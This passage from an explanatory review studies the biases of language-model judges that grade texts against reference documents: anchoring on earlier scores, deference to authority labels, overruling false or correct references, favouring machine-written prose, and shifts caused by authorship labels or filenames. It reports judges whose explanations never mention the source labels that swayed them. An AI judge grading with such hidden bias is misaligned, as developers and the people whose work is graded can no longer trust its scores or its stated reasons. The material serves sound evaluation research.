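| Warning | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 |

Neither the instruction to analyze step by step nor the warning reduced the effect. Step-by-step analysis raised the score given without earlier results but barely changed the score given with them, so the gap grew. The warning raised both scores. It also stopped the score from varying with how high the previous score was, but earlier results still lowered it by a similar amount overall. The test used one text and one judge.

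A warning worked better in a different task, judging whether marketing messages complied with rules. Showing GPT-4.1 a wrong earlier label lowered its accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5% on 219 messages. With the warning, accuracy was 74.4% whether or not the wrong label was shown. A developer would therefore need to test a warning on the actual grading task, while leaving the earlier score out of the prompt avoids the problem.

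### References with a grade attached

Kapetanovic and colleagues didn't test reference documents, but their result is a reason to be careful with a prompt that says the engineer's survey is worth 8 out of 10. Unlike a random score, though, the 8 is relevant because it defines the scale. If the developer relabels the same survey as a 6, scores for all candidates should fall by about two points.

Anchoring bias would instead pull every score toward the label. Suppose a judge would give two surveys 5 and 6, but moves each score a fifth of the way toward a label of 8. The scores become 5.6 and 6.4, which both round to 6. The order is the same before rounding, but whole-number scores no longer separate the two surveys.

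In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) tested how references labelled with a score affect the grading of short answers. They ran the study after noticing that adding one sample answer labelled 4 to the prompt for grading a financial assistant changed the scores of unrelated answers. In their experiment, five judges scored about 4,800 answers from 1 to 5, either with no reference or with one labelled from 1 to 5. The references labelled 5 came with the test sets, and language models wrote the weaker ones to match the description of each score.

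With a reference labelled 1 to 4, three of the judges (DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen3 models) tended to give answers a score close to the label. For these judges, a weak reference therefore pulled down the scores of ordinary answers instead of making them look better by contrast. References labelled 5 caused no such clustering and gave the best match with human ratings, although they changed between 35% and 49% of the scores compared with using no reference.

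Li and colleagues therefore recommend giving the judge a full-mark reference. Their experiment can't show whether the reference's score or its text pulled the ratings, because a reference labelled 2 was also a worse answer than one labelled 5. Labelling the same text 2 in some prompts and 4 in others would help separate the two effects.

One result on long surveys hints that the score given to a reference isn't always the main influence on ratings. In *SurveyBench*, adding a human survey with a fixed score of 5 lowered the systems' content scores from almost 5 to between 4.0 and 4.4. If the ratings had only moved toward the reference's score, they would have stayed near 5, so the comparison with the human text, or the instruction to treat it as the standard, must have had a larger effect.

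Some developers use graded examples deliberately. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) describes a prompt that includes an answer to a different question in the same category, along with the score the judge model gave it earlier, to keep the judge's scale steady across questions. The example can be a good answer, a bad one or one of each. Including one of each at least shows the judge both ends of the scale. In the survey task, adding a weak survey labelled 3 beside the engineer's 8 might keep scores from clustering around a single number.

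### Calling a document expert work

A judge may also defer to a reference because of how the prompt describes it. *RevisEval*'s pairwise prompt calls the reference "reliable", and RefEval's wording is similar. If the reference is wrong or out of date, that description may make the judge less likely to trust a better candidate.

The closest evidence comes from editing candidate answers. In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) added an invented citation to one answer in each pair. GPT-4o then changed its verdict on 21% of pairs, compared with 7.5% when it judged unchanged pairs twice. For ChatGPT, the figures were 34% and 9%. For GPT-4 Turbo, they were 15% and 14%, so the citation had little measurable effect on its verdicts.

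These percentages include changes in either direction, but Ye and colleagues also describe cases in which a judge openly preferred an answer because of its fake citation. Fake books and quotations influenced the judges more than fake web addresses did. An expert's survey contains hundreds of real citations, so it may look authoritative even if the prompt doesn't say who wrote it.

Kapetanovic and colleagues cite an experiment by Germani and Spitale (2025) that comes closer to testing the effect of a label. Changing only the stated source of a text lowered agreement in the models' assessments from 95% to 15%. A developer could test a reference the same way by presenting the engineer's survey as an expert's work, as a language model's work, and without any description. If the judge relies on the text, the candidates' scores should stay about the same. None of the studies described here included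 this test.

### Changing a reference's form but not its content

No published experiment seems to have changed the length, style or structure of an expert-written reference while keeping its content the same, and measured how the candidates' scores changed. Without one, we can't tell how much of the pull toward a reference comes from its wording and organisation and how much from its facts and choice of topics.

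A few tests on short texts come close to testing this. *Judging the Judges* changed the order of several accepted answers in the prompt. Larger judges gave the same verdicts, while most smaller ones were more sensitive to the order. When Zhang added a sentence to the reference saying that some of its details might be irrelevant, at most 8% of verdicts changed. Replacing the reference with one for another question changed 34% to 50% of verdicts on one test set. On these short answers, changing the reference's content affected verdicts much more than slightly changing its form.

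Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested the effect of wording more directly with a method called DIV-REF. A model paraphrases a human-written reference ten times, GPT-4 grades the response against each version, and the ten scores are averaged. On news summaries, the Spearman correlation with human ratings rose from 0.40 with the original reference to 0.44. On story endings it rose from 0.25 to 0.27, still well below the 0.33 that GPT-4 reached without a reference. Wording therefore explains less than a third of the drop caused by using human endings as references, and perhaps none of it, because averaging ten scores also reduces random error. Most of the drop probably came from comparing a story with one particular plot.

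Researchers already have tools for the missing experiment, but have used them on candidate texts rather than references. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) gives prompts that make GPT-4o polish an answer's style, or lengthen it by about half, without changing its facts or conclusions. A developer could apply the same prompts to the engineer's survey and have an editor reorganise another copy by cost instead of pipe material. An expert would need to check that each version kept the original content.

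The judge would then grade the same candidates against every version of the reference. If all the scores rose or fell together, the new version would have made the judge more lenient or stricter. If surveys organised by cost improved relative to those organised by pipe material only when the reference was also organised by cost, the judge would be rewarding resemblance to the reference.

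## When the judge overrules or undervalues the reference

A judge can also give the reference too little weight. Suppose the engineer's survey reports that a new standard has shortened the recommended distance between listening devices, and a candidate repeats the new figure. A judge trained on the old figure may mark the candidate wrong, even though the prompt contains the right one. A judge may also score the engineer's survey too low, even if it finds no factual errors, because it is biased toward prose written by language models.

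### Swapping the correct answer for a false one

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested whether judges follow a reference that contradicts the answer they would otherwise accept. For example, the correct answer to a question about what Iceland is made up of is "volcanoes". The team replaced this reference with "glaciers" and had GPT-4o write two one-sentence candidates, one for each answer. The judge should accept "volcanoes" and reject "glaciers" when given the original reference, and do the reverse when given the false one. Accuracy is the share of verdicts that agree with whichever reference is in the prompt.

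The test used about 3,450 questions from four datasets. In a random swap, the false reference was another answer of the same type from the same dataset, so a question about a goalkeeper might get the name of someone who never played football. In a plausible swap, GPT-5 wrote a believable wrong answer, such as the glaciers. The team kept only swaps that contradicted the judges' own beliefs.

The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each judge lost when a randomly swapped reference replaced the original. SciQ contains science questions, NQ-Open contains general questions, FreshQA contains questions whose answers may change over time, and PopQA contains mostly "who" questions.

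| Judge | SciQ | NQ-Open | FreshQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| Qwen-3-30B, with reasoning | 13.8 | 7.2 | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| Qwen-3-4B, with reasoning | 40.0 | 14.6 | 10.5 | 3.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 41.1 | 27.2 | 24.8 | 13.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 41.1 | 27.6 | 23.9 | 13.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 42.3 | 23.7 | 23.3 | 15.0 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 44.3 | 23.7 | 23.2 | 11.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0 | 30.8 | 27.4 | 19.5 |
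| GPT-4o | 48.7 | 37.3 | 32.8 | 27.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 49.3 | 30.4 | 24.1 | 11.2 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 49.3 | 28.9 | 28.4 | 13.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 57.6 | 24.2 | 16.2 | 7.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 59.8 | 33.4 | 26.2 | 13.5 |
| Average, random swaps | 41.4 | 24.0 | 20.5 | 11.6 |
| Average, plausible swaps | 13.1 | 4.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

On SciQ, GPT-4o fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, Qwen-3-30B with reasoning from 99.0% to 85.2%, and GPT-5 from 97.6% to 95.3%. Lee and colleagues stress that larger models didn't follow the reference more reliably than smaller ones. But Qwen-3-30B did much better when it reasoned before answering, and GPT-5, the newest judge in the test, barely fell. The problem may therefore be much smaller in the models developers use today.

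With a false reference on SciQ, GPT-4o accepted 14% of the candidates that matched the reference and about 15% of those that contradicted it. Its accuracy of 49.8% came from rejecting most candidates of both kinds, not from guessing. It graded as if a candidate had to agree with both the reference and its own answer. Qwen-2.5-72B accepted 77% of the candidates that contradicted the false reference, because they matched its own answer. In the leak detection example, a judge like GPT-4o would penalise a survey for using the new standard, while one like Qwen-2.5-72B would pass a survey that used the old standard.

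### Evidence that the judge's beliefs are the cause

Lee and colleagues also used each judge's own wrong answers as the false references. The judges' accuracy was then almost the same with false references as with true ones, so they could follow a false reference when they agreed with it.

On the questions the judges had answered wrongly, the true reference was the one that contradicted them. If every conflict caused errors, accuracy should have been lower with the true reference, but it was about the same. Perhaps the judges had little confidence in their wrong answers and accepted the right one when it was in the reference.

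Two other comparisons suggest that the strength of the belief matters. One replaced people's names with either very famous or very obscure ones, and all the judges lost more accuracy with the famous names. A model has learned that Dwayne Johnson did not play the Elephant Man, but it may have learned nothing that rules out an obscure name. On FreshQA, judges also lost less accuracy on questions about fast-changing facts than on questions about facts that never change. This is encouraging for references with recent information, because judges seem more likely to follow the reference on subjects where what they learned in training is most likely to be out of date.

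### Asking the judge to follow the reference

The team tried several prompts with GPT-4o. The table shows how many points of accuracy it lost with each one.

| Prompt | SciQ, random | SciQ, plausible | PopQA, random | PopQA, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.7 | 22.0 | 27.1 | 10.9 |
| Base the verdict only on the reference | 34.1 | 20.2 | 18.5 | 10.4 |
| Examples of swapped references | 49.2 | 26.6 | 25.9 | 12.4 |
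| Think step by step | 66.2 | 17.8 | 15.7 | 2.3 |
| Step by step, majority of several replies | 65.4 | 11.8 | 16.7 | 2.0 |

A direct instruction to rely on the reference helped on all four datasets, but GPT-4o still lost a third of its accuracy on SciQ with random swaps. Step-by-step thinking reduced the loss from plausible swaps on every dataset but increased the loss from random swaps on every dataset except PopQA. A drop of 66 points on SciQ leaves accuracy at 34% at most, well below chance.

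In one example, the question asks for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, and the false reference and the candidate answer are both "Bing Russell". Thinking step by step, GPT-4o writes that the reference is incorrect, that the candidate repeats the error, and that the answer should be Shere Khan, then marks the candidate incorrect. Lee and colleagues read 50 cases in which step-by-step thinking had turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and GPT-4o relied on its own knowledge in all of them.

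Reasoning helped Qwen-3-30B on these same random swaps. The difference may be that its reasoning version was trained to think before answering, while GPT-4o was only told to.

### When overruling is the right decision

GPT-4o was right about the book in the Mowgli case, but the test counts its verdict as an error because the test defines a correct answer as one that matches the reference. That definition suits a benchmark with carefully checked references, or one that asks about an invented world. It suits a survey less well, because a developer wants to know whether the survey is right.

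Whether a judge should overrule the reference depends on which of the two is wrong more often. Suppose the engineer's survey is wrong on 3 of 100 claims and the judge on 10, with independent errors. They will disagree on about 12 claims, and the engineer will be right on almost 10 of those, so a judge that always trusts itself would do harm. If the error rates were reversed, the judge would be right on almost 10 of the 12. This is realistic for some machine-written references, since Krumdick and colleagues found faults in 15 of the 40 they checked from MT-Bench.

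Krumdick and colleagues also saw judges follow false references about finance and mathematics, and the physics models described earlier followed false solutions. A judge may be more confident about who Mowgli's enemy is than about the result of a long calculation. If so, it will correct the reference on familiar facts but accept its errors on specialised ones, where an expert reference is supposed to help most.

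A developer could ask the judge to list every claim where it disagrees with the reference, and have an expert check the list. The expert would find errors in the reference and gaps in the judge's knowledge. Lee and colleagues did not test this.

Judges rarely face such conflicts when the references are good. In *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash graded short factual answers against human-written references, and a small manual check found 97% of its verdicts correct.

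Lee and colleagues limit their conclusions to question answering, and the answers they tested were only a sentence long. A survey contains hundreds of claims, so one conflict should change its overall score much less, and the judge may not notice it. Grading with a checklist drawn from the engineer's survey is closer to their test, because the judge gives a separate verdict on each fact.

### A preference for machine-written prose

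The judge may also undervalue a human reference without disputing any of its facts. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, had five language models choose between two descriptions of the same product, scientific paper or film, one written by a person and one by a model. Each model saw every pair in both orders. People also chose between such descriptions, without knowing who had written them.

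| Item described | Model that wrote the text | People chose the model's text (%) | Models chose it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 36 | 89 |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29 | 66 |
| Paper abstracts | GPT-4 | 61 | 78 |
| Paper abstracts | GPT-3.5 | 49 | 60 |
| Films | GPT-4 | 58 | 70 |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 57 | 56 |

The models favoured machine-written text more than people did in five of the six rows. The difference was largest for product advertisements. For abstracts, the closest of the three to a survey article, it was 11 to 17 points. The human figures are rough because they come from 13 research assistants, with six for each kind of item. The models had to recommend a product, paper or film, which is a different task from judging writing quality.

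Using a judge from a different company probably won't remove this preference. Žatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the same choices to see whether each model favoured its own writing over that of other models. The average advantage was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6, so the data don't show that models favour their own writing. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77% to 95% of the time. These models date from 2024 or earlier.

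The preference also doesn't appear in every kind of writing. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) had GPT-4 write its own versions of 30 short passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a book that retells one small incident in many styles. Judges then chose the version that better matched the intended style. Without authorship labels, 13 language models chose GPT-4's version 49.4% of the time, slightly less often than human readers, who chose it 55.3% of the time.

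Two earlier results on long documents are consistent with judges preferring machine prose. Without a reference, the judge in *SurveyBench* scored machine-written surveys above published human ones, and the judge in the Wikipedia comparison preferred the best agent's articles on most criteria. But the machine-written texts may have been better by the standards in the prompt. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers need experts to compare the same human and machine documents without knowing who wrote them.

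### OpenAI's comparison with professional work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compares models' work with professionals' work on workplace tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied the tasks and their own finished work, which includes reports, spreadsheets and slides. A task takes a professional seven hours on average. Other experts in the same occupation compared the professional's work with a model's without being told which was which, and each comparison took them more than an hour.

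OpenAI also built an automated grader from GPT-5 to make the same comparisons on a public set of 220 tasks. It agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, and the experts agreed with one another 70.8% of the time. These figures give half credit when one side declares a tie and the other picks a winner, so a grader that always declared a tie would score at least 50%. Patwardhan and colleagues left out 12 tasks that the grader could not handle reliably.

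The grader agreed with experts less often when it assessed work by OpenAI's more capable models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to models' tendency to favour their own answers. Strong work is also harder to tell apart from a professional's, and experts agreed with one another less often when judging it.

An agreement rate can't show whether a grader undervalues human work. Suppose experts prefer the professional's work on 60 of 100 tasks, and two graders each agree with the experts on 66. The first grader wrongly prefers the model's work 17 times and the professional's 17 times, so it also prefers the professional's work on 60 tasks. The second wrongly prefers the model's work 30 times and the professional's 4 times, so it prefers the professional's work on only 34. Only the second grader is biased against human work, but their agreement rates are the same. OpenAI could show whether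 the grader has this bias by publishing how often it and the experts each preferred the professional's work.

### What happens when the anchor's score is too low

Suppose the engineer's survey deserves an 8, but the judge gives it 6.8 because the prose is plain. Two candidates have totals of 8.8 and 7.2. Under RACE's formula, their relative scores rise from 52.4 and 47.4 to 56.4 and 51.4. Their order stays the same, but the weaker candidate is now above 50 and so appears to beat the expert. This matters little to a developer who only wants to rank systems, but it misleads one who wants to know whether a system has reached expert level.

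The ranking should also hold if the judge undervalues some human references more than others, because RACE's formula is not very sensitive to the reference's score. Only systems with very close scores could change places.

Win-or-lose grading is more vulnerable, because both candidates may beat an undervalued survey, and the comparison then no longer separates them.

The order can also change if the judge favors one candidate's prose over another's. In the product test, models chose GPT-4's descriptions 53 percentage points more often than people did, and GPT-3.5's 37 points more often. People and models still ranked GPT-4 above GPT-3.5, but that 16-point difference in bias could reverse the order of two closely matched systems. Scoring the reference accurately wouldn't correct this bias, because it affects the candidates' own scores.

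Developers can test their own reference for this effect by having the judge score the engineer's survey and a copy with the same content but polished prose. If experts rate the two versions equally but the judge scores the polished one higher, it is undervaluing the original for its style.

### Hiding or showing which text is human

Telling the judge that a person wrote the reference can raise the reference's score, sometimes too much. When Haverals and Martin repeated their test with correct labels, the models chose GPT-4's passages 29.8% of the time, down from 49.4% without labels. When they reversed the labels, so that GPT-4's passages appeared to be human, the models chose them 64.1% of the time. People shifted in the same direction but less, from 55.3% without labels to 47.8% with correct ones and 61.5% with reversed ones. Plain labels such as "AI-authored" and "Human-authored" had about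 the same effect on the models, so Queneau's fame was not the cause.

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, attached invented source labels to pairs of answers and then swapped them. Six judges tended to favour answers attributed to an expert, then those attributed to a human, then a language model, then an unknown source. Their explanations almost never mentioned the label, so reading them won't reveal its influence to a developer.

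Swapping the labels "1950" and "2025" on factual answers also changed how often GPT-4o chose a given answer, by 30 percentage points in favour of the newer date. A visible publication date might therefore lower an older survey's score even if its content is still sound, though few references are as old as 1950.

Labels saying who produced a text can also affect a judge's scores. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten judges rated sets of story ideas from 1 to 7. The same sets averaged about 4.9 when labelled "your own selection" and about 4.5 when labelled as another language model's work, regardless of who had made them.

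A filename can change the score that a current model gives. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) submitted four of his own documents, of 340 to 2,915 words, under six filenames and collected 10,944 scores. Compared with a neutral or human name, a language model's name in the filename lowered the average score by 0.09 points out of 10 with GPT-6.1 Sol and by 0.20 with Gemini 4 Argon, but raised it by 0.12 with Claude Sonnet 5.5.

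Some individual documents showed larger effects than these averages. The choice of filename changed Claude's average score for one document by as much as 0.85 points. The direction of the effect also varied between documents, so a developer can't correct for the bias by adding a constant.

Shifts of this size matter when scores are close. If the reference scores 8 and a filename lowers a candidate's total from 8.8 to 8.6, the candidate's RACE score falls by about 0.6 points, twice the lead that LongCat's agent had over ChatGPT's. Giving the reference and every candidate neutral filenames removes this source of error.
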